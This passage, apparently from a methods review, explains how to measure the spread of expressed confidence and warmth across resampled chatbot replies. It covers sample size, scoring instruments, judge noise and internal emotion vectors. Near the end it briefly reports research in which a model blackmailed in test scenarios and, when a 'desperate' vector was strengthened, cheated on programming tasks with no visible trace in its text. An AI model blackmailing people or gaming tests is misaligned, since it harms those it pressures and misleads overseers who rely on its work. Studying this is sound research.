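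A few replies are enough to identify the majority response because most prompts draw mostly one kind of reply. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, the majority of three replies will be a refusal 99.3% of the time. If it refuses 60% of the time, that figure drops to 65%. Even when three replies give the right majority, they provide almost no information about spread, as the first row of the table shows.

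Hosseini and colleagues drew ten replies per condition at a temperature of 1 and reported how often each model gave its most common rating. The median across models ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. If a model picked each rating on a five-point scale with equal probability, the most common one would take about 38% of ten replies on average, because some rating will come out ahead by luck. The models were clearly more consistent than that. Hosseini and colleagues also describe the results as well above chance, but they put chance at 20%, which makes the margin look larger than it is.

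The share of replies that give the most common rating is also a weak measure of spread. If a model rates a patient's responsibility 4 in seven of ten replies, that share is 70% whether the other three ratings are 5s or 1s.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, went further and concluded that one reply per simulated employee was enough. They had models fill in a workplace survey as particular employees, and repeated 30 of the employee profiles 20 times with each of 31 models. They measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between profiles rather than between repeats. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across the models, with a median of 0.87, and 23 models matched or exceeded a published figure of 0.78 for people.

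That supports their use of single replies to rank models on how well they imitate a group of people, but it would not support measuring tone from single replies. With a correlation of 0.87, 13% of the variance still comes from differences between repeats. The correlation would also be higher if the profiles were more varied, even if the repeats for each profile were just as scattered.

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, chose 190 replies per prompt because they wanted to compare whole distributions of ratings with those of people from the United States, Mexico and Chile. To find the sample size they needed, they picked one prompt that they expected to vary a lot, about feeling close to others after doing badly on a test. They drew 300 replies to it from five of their six models in each cultural role. From each pool of 300, they drew two random subsets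 of equal size and tested whether the ratings differed, repeating this 20 times for each size from 10 to 200. The smallest size at which all 20 tests gave a p-value above 0.05 was 190, averaged across these pools.

This rule doesn't show how many replies a study needs. Both subsets come from the same pool, so about 5% of the tests should give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. All 20 tests will therefore pass about 36% of the time, whatever the size of the subsets.

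Still, 190 replies are enough to measure spread well. They give a relative error of about 5% for a standard deviation and a 98% chance of including at least one reply of a kind that occurs 2% of the time. But drawing that many requires a lot of sampling. With 48 prompts, three cultural roles and six models, the main experiment took 164,160 replies.

Fifty replies per claim is a reasonable minimum for measuring variation in confidence and emotional tone, and 150 or more per prompt is better when a rare reply could matter. A pilot of ten replies can show how they divide among claims, and therefore how many replies the full study will need.

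### Errors that inflate or hide spread

Small changes in wording can be mistaken for sampling variation, for instance when a script inserts the current time or shuffles the answer options. In an extreme case, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same survey in Lithuanian and English, and the average rating for an item moved by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between two runs in the same language. Saving the complete text of every request, including the system prompt, makes changes in wording easy to find.

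Reusing stored replies, by contrast, reduces the spread to zero. Research software often keeps a copy of each reply and returns it when the same request comes up again, which saves money. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė avoided this by giving every repeat a new random seed. If long replies match word for word at a temperature of 1, a cache is the first thing to check for.

A length limit can make replies look more or less varied than they are. Larsen capped replies at 512 tokens, which may be enough to tell a refusal from compliance but can cut off the end of a longer answer. If one reply about the mole opens with reassurance and another ends with it, a cap could make two equally warm replies look different. It could also hide a real difference that appears only at the end. The researcher should set the limit well above the longest expected reply and flag any reply that reaches it.

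Replacing awkward replies can also reduce the measured variation. When a model returned invalid output, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's software sent a stricter reminder and asked again. That makes sense for a survey that needs complete answers, but the new reply isn't a resample because the prompt has changed. In a study of tone, a refusal or a rambling answer may be the variation researchers want to measure. Such replies should stay in the data, and the number of failed calls should appear beside the results.

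## Scoring expressed confidence

After sampling the replies and sorting them by claim, a researcher scores how confident each one sounds. The score usually comes from a percentage the model states, a table that maps hedges to probabilities, or a rating of the text by a judge model or human readers.

Different scoring methods can give different results for the same reply. The hedged reply about the mole begins "Probably, yes." Asking the model for a percentage might produce 95%, while a table that converts words to probabilities might score "probably" as 0.7. A reader who also considers "I think", "seem" and "may" might score the reply as 0.6.

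The gaps can be large. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number.

Decisiveness depends on what a reader infers, so human readers come closest to measuring it directly. The other instruments are cheaper substitutes.

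### Stated percentages

A model's stated confidence percentage is easy to collect, but it can miss the variation in wording that matters in a study of tone. The model can state 95% confidence in both a firm reply and a hedged one, and users who don't ask for the number never see it.

Stated percentages also tend to cluster near the top of the scale, which researchers call saturation. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, registered predictions about this in advance, then asked seven small open models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two of them never went below 50.

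Saturation makes a model look steady. If it states 95% almost every time, the measured spread is close to zero, but right and wrong answers get the same number, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Any remaining spread may come from a few replies. If 97 replies state 95% and three state 50%, the standard deviation is 7.7 points, and without those three it would be zero.

Larger models also tend to give the same few confidence scores. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those.

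Models were still overconfident in more recent tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) asked models from six labs for their confidence and found that it was above 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. In October, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found two GPT-6 models clearly more overconfident than specialised models at spotting false statements. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence gave no useful information about whether an answer was right and mostly reflected which model had answered.

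Cacioli's study and most of Dai and Wang's ran at temperature zero, so they show bunching across different questions, not across repeated samples of one question. Dai and Wang repeated part of their work at a temperature of 1, and 88% of GPT-5.2's numbers were still multiples of five.

Changing the scale helps a little. In all seven models that Dai and Wang compared, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than a scale from 0 to 100. On their measure of efficiency, where 1 means the stated confidence captures all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. One likely reason is that the models mostly use multiples of five on the 0 to 100 scale, so a scale with 21 steps loses little. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. A scale from 60 to 100 also did worse, because the stated confidence still clustered near the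 top.

Cacioli also tried replacing the numbers with ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. This may have happened because the instruction asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct before the model had given one, so many models may have chosen a label and skipped the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used the same ten labels but avoided this problem by showing each model its earlier answer along with the question.

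The wording of the request also affects the stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching between equivalent prompts changed the stated confidence in a fixed answer by at least 0.2 in 4% to 9% of cases. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models were more stable under such changes. A study should therefore use the same wording throughout.

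That doesn't fully solve the problem, because the wording of the answer also affects the number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* gave five open models correct answers to rate. Replacing one accepted form of an answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114, about twice the difference in stated confidence between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one (0.056). Two replies that make the same claim may therefore get different percentages just because they word it differently.

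### Hedges mapped to probabilities

A table of hedges scores the text that users see. It always gives the same text the same score, takes almost no compute, and doesn't need the model to describe itself. But it detects only the hedges it lists, so it would miss a reply that expresses doubt by asking a question. A simple word search would also score "not likely" as "likely".

A trained model can cover more phrases than a table. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 human ratings of 10,000 sentences and trained a small model to predict each sentence's average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5 was off by about 17 points with the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues, and by about 14 with a simpler prompt.

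The comparison probably makes the small model look better than it is. Language models had written each sentence to express a set level of confidence, and Tao and colleagues kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of the average for that level. This left 12,762 ratings and made the target scores more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Also, only 64 of the 1,622 sentences in the final test were high-confidence, although models usually write decisively.

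Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but readers also disagree because the wording can be ambiguous. Tao and colleagues point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* preserves more of this disagreement by asking readers for a range. Seven to ten people in each of seven languages gave the lowest and highest confidence an answer seemed to express. The average range was 0.23 wide in English and 0.29 in Hindi. A difference of 0.05 between two hedges is therefore much smaller than the range a typical reader gives for either one.

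Ratings also varied with the reader's language. Italian and Hindi readers rated the least certain phrases higher than English, French and German readers did, while Japanese readers rated the most certain phrases lower than most other readers did. GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language, so part of the difference may come from the phrases. Either way, a table made for English readers shouldn't be used to score replies in Japanese.

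The same study compared hedges with other signals of confidence in 23 versions of open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedges, and confidence stated as a number. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. On open questions, hedges did better than token probabilities, but the confidence they expressed still differed from accuracy by 0.49 on average. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

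### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning for the model

If a model consistently used each hedge for the same level of confidence, a researcher could build a separate table for that model from its behaviour.

Liu and Cohan's averages of intrinsic confidence for each hedge, which they call marker internal confidence, are not steady enough for that. The averages lie close together and also shift between kinds of task. For GPT-5, a hedge's average varied across datasets with a standard deviation of 18% of its mean, so a hedge that averaged 0.70 overall would typically average between 0.57 and 0.83 on a given dataset. Across the 13 models, this percentage ranged from 11% for the two Gemini 3 models to 40% for Llama 3.1 8B.

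Difficulty explains part of the shift. For several models, the average intrinsic confidence accompanying a given hedge was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" can go with higher intrinsic confidence on an easy quiz than on a hard one.

The order of the hedges appears more stable across datasets than their values, but much of this stability comes from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the markers, and the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

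For many models, whether a sentence has a hedge is a more reliable clue to intrinsic confidence than which hedge it has. The share of replies with any hedge is therefore useful to report beside a finer score. It should be measured with ordinary prompts, because Liu and Cohan told their models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, which may have changed how the models hedged.

### Judge models and human readers

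A judge model reads the whole reply, so it can classify "almost impossible" as a denial and detect doubt that a table would miss. It is less reliable on long text. Gani and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings for short hedged answers, but only 0.63 for longer passages. A reply about a mole, with several sentences of advice, may be closer to the longer passages.

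A weaker judge's scores can depend heavily on details of the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores for short answers had a correlation of 0.44 with human ratings when it scored the answers one at a time, and 0.83 when it scored them in batches of 20.

Their judge prompt also calls for the maximum score when a reply dodges the question, and one of its examples scores "not enough information" at 1.0. In a study of tone, any replies to the mole question that offered no opinion would then count as the most decisive, so they belong in a separate group.

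The prompt's examples also mix two kinds of rating. A sentence with "probably" gets 0.689, while one with "likely" gets 0.267, though people usually take the two words to mean similar things. This may be because some human ratings in the validation data came from a survey about the probabilities that words express, and others from a dataset about how assertive a passage sounds. A sentence can state modest odds assertively, so the prompt should ask for either probability or assertiveness. To measure decisiveness, it should name the claim and ask how likely the reply makes that claim seem.

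Human readers need equally clear instructions, because someone who knows about moles might otherwise rate whether the advice is right instead of how sure it sounds. The multilingual study avoided this by asking readers how likely the AI model appeared to consider its answer correct. Human ratings are too expensive for thousands of replies, but a few hundred are enough to check a judge model on the kind of text it will score.

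### Nine models putting forecasts into words

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026) directly measured whether models choose the same words for the same input. The study gave each of nine models 100 simulated forecasts, each a list of 100 probabilities such as another program might produce. The lists differed in their central value and spread.

The model had to describe each forecast with one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The forecasts appeared in six contexts: floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the northern lights. The plan was to run each prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9, giving 60,000 replies per model.

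The consistency score is the share of pairs among the ten repetitions in which the model chose the same phrase both times. If the model chose one phrase five times and another phrase five times, the score would be 0.44.

The calibration score uses pairs of forecasts that received different phrases. It first takes the fraction of pairs in which the stronger phrase went with the higher value, which is about 0.5 if the model chooses phrases at random. It then multiplies that fraction by log(k)/log(7), where k is the number of phrases the model used. A model that used only two phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.36.

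| Model | Likelihood: consistency | Likelihood: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
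| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 used the same phrases every time, and its likelihood phrases rose in step with the forecasts. Their average error against published expert ranges was 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for other models. DeepSeek-R1 7B's likelihood phrases were almost as consistent as GPT-5.4's but barely tracked the forecasts, so consistency alone does not guarantee that the phrases are meaningful.

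The uncertainty scores look worse than they should. All the models used only a few moderate phrases, which the score penalises, but none of the forecasts was very uncertain. From the formulas in the paper, the standard deviation of the probabilities was at most 0.07, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description of any forecast.

The score also ranked the forecasts by a simulation setting that doesn't always match the visible scatter. For example, a forecast centred near 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.035 was ranked as more uncertain than one centred near 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.040. When the researchers ranked the forecasts by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Giving the models the simulation settings in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words.

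In most models, raising the temperature lowered consistency considerably and improved calibration slightly. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring rule, because a model that samples rarer phrases uses more of the list and loses fewer points. GPT-5.4's scores stayed stable across temperatures.

We can infer less about ordinary replies from these results than the perfect scores suggest. The models had to pick from fixed lists, which limited how much their wording could vary, and they were describing someone else's forecast rather than their own confidence in a claim. Six of the nine models had only four to eight billion parameters. GPT-5.4 can reliably map a number to a word, but its free-text replies about a mole might still open with "Yes" one time and "Probably" the next.

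### Removing scorer noise

When a judge model gives different scores to the same text, a researcher can measure that noise by scoring identical texts several times and then subtract it. If the noise is independent of the true scores, the variances add up:

observed variance = true variance + noise variance

Suppose the confidence scores for replies that make the same claim have a standard deviation of 0.15, and scoring one text repeatedly gives a standard deviation of 0.10. The true variance between replies is 0.0225 − 0.0100 = 0.0125, so the true standard deviation is about 0.11. Subtracting the standard deviations would give 0.05, which is far too low.

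The corrected figure is less certain than the observed one. With 50 replies, the 95% interval for the observed figure of 0.15 is about 0.125 to 0.187. Even if the noise is known exactly, the interval for the corrected figure is 0.08 to 0.16. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the scorer is too noisy to detect any spread in that sample.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, offers a workable design for the noise check. Its judge scored 200 items per task ten times each. The published intervals, 0.009 to 0.021 wide, are for the mean score over many items, in which noise in single scores largely cancels out. The correction therefore needs the variance of the repeated scores for each item.

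Scorers are often noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models rated the quality of the same replies 50 times. Their reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences, was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats values above 0.7 as acceptable.

In the worked example, reliability is 0.0125/0.0225, or 0.56. Averaging two independent scores for each reply halves the noise variance and raises reliability to 0.71. A reliability figure from another study can't replace this calculation. The same judge will be less reliable on replies that make the same claim, because these usually differ less than answers to unrelated questions.

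Running the judge at temperature zero also reduces the noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the judges' sampling temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores. But at temperature zero the judges were still too harsh or too lenient by about the same amount, and averaging repeated scores made the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

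A constant bias in the judge doesn't change the spread of scores, but errors that depend on an answer's wording do. Rescoring the same answers can miss these errors because the judge may repeat them every time, so only a comparison with human ratings can reveal them. On short hedged answers, the typical difference between Gani and colleagues' judge and human ratings was 0.14. If all of that were random error, removing it would reduce an observed standard deviation of 0.15 to about 0.06.

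### What to report

The table shows a suggested format, with invented results for 50 replies that all advise seeing a doctor about the mole within two weeks. Each reply also ends with a stated percentage. A score of 0.95 or more counts as the ceiling, following Cacioli.

| | Judge's rating | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Within-claim standard deviation, observed | 0.15 | 0.01 |
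| Within-claim standard deviation, corrected for scorer noise | 0.11 | not needed |
| 5th percentile | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 95th percentile | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Share of replies at the ceiling | 12% | 92% |

In the second column, the share at the ceiling shows that the percentages are saturated, and the judge's ratings show that the wording varies. The standard deviation alone would make the model look very steady.

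Scoring noise increases the standard deviation and spreads the percentiles apart. Subtracting the noise variance corrects the standard deviation but not the percentiles. Averaging several scores per reply brings the percentiles closer to their true values. With 50 replies, the 5th percentile depends on the lowest two or three, so it is a rough estimate unless the sample is larger.

When a prompt produces several claims, each needs its own column. Replies without a usable score need their own line. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports how often a model gives a readable confidence separately from how accurate that confidence is, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers should publish the table with the full scoring prompt, the scale, and the judge's version and temperature so that others can repeat the scoring.

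## Scoring warmth and emotional tone

Confidence can be scored on one scale, but emotional tone needs at least four. Warmth is the good intent, friendliness and care that readers infer from a reply. Comfort is how much the reply would ease a worried reader's distress. Alarm is how much danger and urgency it conveys. Emotional intensity is how strongly the words express feeling, whatever the feeling is.

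The definition of warmth follows Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took it from a social psychology theory that treats warmth as a judgement about whether others mean to help or harm. They also note that researchers define warmth differently, so a study should print the exact wording it gave its raters for this scale and the other three.

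A single score from negative to positive, usually called sentiment, runs these qualities together. Here are two invented replies to the mole question.

- **Kind warning:** "I'm sorry, I know this is frightening. A mole that changes shape can be melanoma, a dangerous cancer, so please see a doctor this week."
- **Cheerful dismissal:** "Great news! Moles change all the time, so relax and enjoy your summer."

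Words like "sorry", "frightening", "dangerous" and "cancer" lower the warning's sentiment score, while "great", "relax" and "enjoy" raise the dismissal's. Using sentiment to measure warmth would therefore make the dismissal seem kinder. When warmth and alarm are scored separately, the warning scores high on both.

A more positive reply is not always a better one. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of the companion app Replika, argues that uniformly positive emotion can be a problem because people at high risk sometimes need firm limits as well as encouragement.

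### A low score for a kind reply

In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) wrote to chatbots as a young person worried about a suicidal friend, first in March 2023 and again in August 2024. They ran the replies through LIWC-22, a program that counts words in psychological categories. Its Tone score goes from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 means mostly positive emotion. Two trained school counsellors also rated the replies' empathy as low, medium or high.

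| Chatbot | Tone, 2023 | Tone, 2024 | Empathy, 2023 | Empathy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, later Gemini | 76.5 | 80.0 | High | High |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 64.4 | 63.2 | High | High |
| Claude 2 | – | 57.7 | – | High |
| Bing Chat, later Copilot | 38.0 | 32.1 | Medium | High |

The counsellors described Copilot's 2024 replies as calm, supportive and urgent. They had not found Bing Chat calm or supportive the year before, yet its Tone score was higher than Copilot's. Every chatbot was writing about suicide, so the subject alone can't explain why Copilot scored so low.

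All seven chatbots in the 2024 round scored "high" on the three-step empathy scale, so the ratings could not show any differences among them.

The study compares chatbots and dates but doesn't compare repeated samples of the same prompt. It gives one Tone score per chatbot per date, so Copilot's six-point drop could be due to a change in the product, the two questions that Campbell and colleagues added in 2024, or random variation between samples from the same model.

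### Choosing an instrument

Word-count dictionaries, like tables of hedges, are quick to run and give the same score each time for the same text. One such tool, LIWC, also scores confidence separately from tone. *Personally speaking* explains that LIWC's Clout score is high for authoritative language and low for tentative language. But word lists ignore context. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* used a similar tool called Empath, which lists "care" under both positive and negative emotion. Its negative list also includes "think" and "see", so it counts two negative words in "I think you should see a doctor".

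Emotion classifiers are small models trained to label text by emotion. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, used one with seven labels: joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and neutral. It had no label for warmth or comfort. They also treated the probability of each label as the intensity of the emotion. This is doubtful, because a classifier can assign a 99% probability of sadness to a sentence that is only mildly sad.

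*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduces a warmth score, SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how probable a text is after phrases such as "The friend said" and "The mentor said" with how probable it is after phrases such as "The stranger said" and "The examiner said". The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, so a reply that is twice as probable after the warm phrases scores about 0.69.

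SocioT Warmth uses only the first 300 characters of a reply, so it would miss a comforting last line in a long one. Ibrahim and colleagues, who used the score to track models during warmth training, describe its warm phrases as starting with "My", as in "My friend said". Cheng and colleagues use phrases like that for a separate score of social closeness, so the two groups' versions of SocioT Warmth may not measure quite the same thing.

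A judge model can score all four scales if it has a written rubric. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that judge models were generally reliable where experts agreed. Experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities. A rubric should therefore put questions about what the reply does before questions about how it feels.

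Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) list ten such behaviours, which they call "tactics", in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. The tactics include validating a feeling, paraphrasing what the person said, and making uplifting statements about the person. In the comforting mole reply, "It makes sense that this is on your mind" is validation. However, 89% to 96% of replies in their larger sample, depending on the model, contained some validation, so a yes-or-no score would hardly vary. Counting the validating phrases, or measuring the share of the reply they take up, could show more variation.

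As with decisiveness, human ratings come closest to measuring warmth directly. All raters need the same information about who wrote the text, because it can affect their ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found a reply less empathic when told that an AI had written it.

Each instrument needs its own check before a researcher relies on it.

| Instrument | Check |
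|---|---|
| Word counts | Read the highest- and lowest-scoring replies, and compare the scores with human ratings |
| Emotion classifier | Test it on chatbot replies, since its training text may be social media posts or television dialogue |
| SocioT Warmth | Test whether it ranks replies to one prompt as people do |
| Judge model | Score the same replies repeatedly, then compare each scale with human ratings |
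| Human ratings | Have several people rate the same replies independently, and report their agreement |

For labels such as "warm" and "cold", a common measure of agreement is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Four annotators labelled 120 texts for Cheng and colleagues' warmth score, and their kappa was above 0.4. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.4 means that two raters agree on 70% of the texts. Those texts covered a wide range of warmth scores, and raters would probably agree less often on resamples of the same prompt, which differ less. For numerical ratings, agreement can be measured with the intraclass correlation.

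The counsellors in Campbell and colleagues' paper discussed their differences until they reached a consensus, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between them. Discussion can produce a sensible label, but it hides how much the label depended on the rater.

A researcher can also test a scorer on replies whose order is known in advance. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used four system prompts with increasing levels of empathy. The average scores for replies written under prompts like these should follow roughly that order.

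### What studies have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how much the warmth or emotional tone of free-text replies varies when one ordinary prompt is sampled repeatedly, though several come close.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues did sample each prompt many times, but their models gave numbers. In each cultural role, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express an emotion. To measure the spread, they calculated the effective number of ratings:

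N_eff = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Here p_i is the share of replies that gave rating i. A model that answered 4 half the time and 5 the other half would have an N_eff of 2. N_eff averaged 2.79 across models for the American role, compared with 4.94 for people. Raising the temperature made no significant difference in most of the models.

This doesn't show that a model's tone is steadier than a person's. The human figure comes from many people answering once each, and one person asked 190 times would presumably vary much less. N_eff also ignores how far apart the answers are, so an even split between 1 and 6 and an even split between 4 and 5 both score 2. As with Brousse and Radpour's ratings, steady numbers don't show that a model's prose is steady.

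Gueorguieva and colleagues studied free text, but they compared replies to many different posts from people seeking support, with only one reply per model to each post. A short template (an optional expression of feeling, then paraphrasing and validation, then mostly advice and information) matched 88% to 92% of the replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 61% of those from human writers. If replies to different posts have such similar structures, resampled replies to the same post probably do too. The strength of the sympathy could still vary within that structure.

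Other studies compare the tone of text from different sources. Xu and colleagues found that four models, including Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to answer emotional posts about climate change in a more neutral tone. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, ChatGPT's replies were 0.92 standard deviations more positive in sentiment than therapists' replies. Neither result measures how much one model's tone varies when the same prompt is sampled again.

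*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) repeated a fixed prompt but measured changes in content rather than tone. *SENSE-7* (2025) had GPT-4o score the empathy of the same conversations ten times, so the variation it measured comes from the judge.

### Reading tone inside the model

Researchers can also look for emotional tone in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average for all emotions to get a vector for each one. The vectors let researchers score the activity at any token as more or less "afraid" or "loving", without implying that the model feels anything.

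The vectors could distinguish warmth from alarm. The "loving" reading rose at the start of the reply in all eight of the team's test conversations, whatever emotion the user had expressed. The "terrified" reading was higher when a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller than when the dose was safe. But the main axis across all the vectors runs from negative to positive emotion, so using that axis alone would have the same problem as using sentiment.

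A reading taken just before the reply begins correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply's first 20 tokens. But that reading is the same for every sample of a prompt, so measuring the spread between samples requires readings from the tokens of each reply. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged such readings over 50 samples for each of six versions of a blackmail scenario. They used the averages to study how often each version led to blackmail and did not report the spread in tone.

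Internal readings of a model's emotion vectors are also poor evidence of how a reply comes across, because they can differ from what a reader sees. When researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model cheated more on programming tasks, but its text showed no clear sign of desperation.

Outside researchers can inspect the internal activity of open models, but not Claude's. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found axes for positivity and intensity in three open models, and shifting the models along those axes changed the emotion in their text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which way a model had been shifted all recognised the change between joy and anger. The method may not work as fully in small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language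 Models* (2026) found vectors that separated emotions but didn't order them from negative to positive.

Internal readings offer a second measure of tone and could show where in a reply two samples diverge. Researchers still need to check these readings against human ratings of resampled replies before using them in place of those ratings.

### When the warmest reply is also the surest

Scoring warmth and decisiveness separately makes it possible to ask whether they rise together. Suppose four resamples give the mole's owner the same advice.

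- **A:** "It may be worth seeing a doctor within two weeks."
- **B:** "Thanks for asking. I think you should see a doctor within two weeks."
- **C:** "It's natural to worry about a change like this. I think you should see a doctor within two weeks, and you don't have to sort this out alone."
- **D:** "I'm so sorry this is frightening you, and I'm really glad you asked. You definitely need to see a doctor within two weeks, and you won't be facing it alone."

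The scores below are also invented. Decisiveness is scored for the claim that the person should see a doctor within two weeks, and the other scales run from 1 to 5.

| Reply | Warmth | Comfort | Alarm | Intensity | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.9 |

If w_i and d_i are the warmth and decisiveness of reply i, and w̄ and d̄ are their means, the correlation is

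r = Σ_i (w_i − w̄)(d_i − d̄) / √[Σ_i (w_i − w̄)² × Σ_i (d_i − d̄)²]

The means are 3 and 0.7. The numerator is 0.8, and the two sums in the denominator are 10 and 0.08, so r = 0.8/√(10 × 0.08) = 0.89. The same calculation for comfort gives r = 0.71.

Someone who rerolls until they get D and keeps it for its kindness also gets the most certain reply. Suppose seven in ten of the model's replies give this advice and the rest contradict it, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.7. The four replies then express the right confidence on average, but D overstates the model's confidence by 0.2. If nearly all the model's replies gave this advice, D would be the reply that best matched its confidence.

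The size of the effect depends on how many replies the person sees. If both scores are roughly normal and the relationship is linear, choosing the warmest of k independent replies raises decisiveness on average by

r × s_d × e_k

where s_d is the standard deviation of decisiveness and e_k is how many standard deviations the highest of k draws lies above the mean, on average. This is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. With r = 0.5 and s_d = 0.15, the increase is 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09.

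In practice, r could be positive or negative. The words that Sofroniew and colleagues' "loving" vector made least likely include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which suggests that warmer text may hedge less. Cheng and colleagues' examples suggest the opposite, because "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" sounds more human than a flat statement of Malawi's capital, and they found that human-like tone is associated with warmth. If r is negative, people who choose the warmest reply will tend to get a more hedged one.

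Four replies are far too few to establish whether two sets of scores are correlated. Unrelated scores would have a correlation of 0.89 or stronger, positive or negative, about 11% of the time. With 50 replies, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68.

The calculation should use only replies that make the same claim. If the "probably harmless" replies are warm and firm while the "see a doctor" replies are cool and hedged, pooling them produces a positive correlation between warmth and confidence even if neither group has one on its own.

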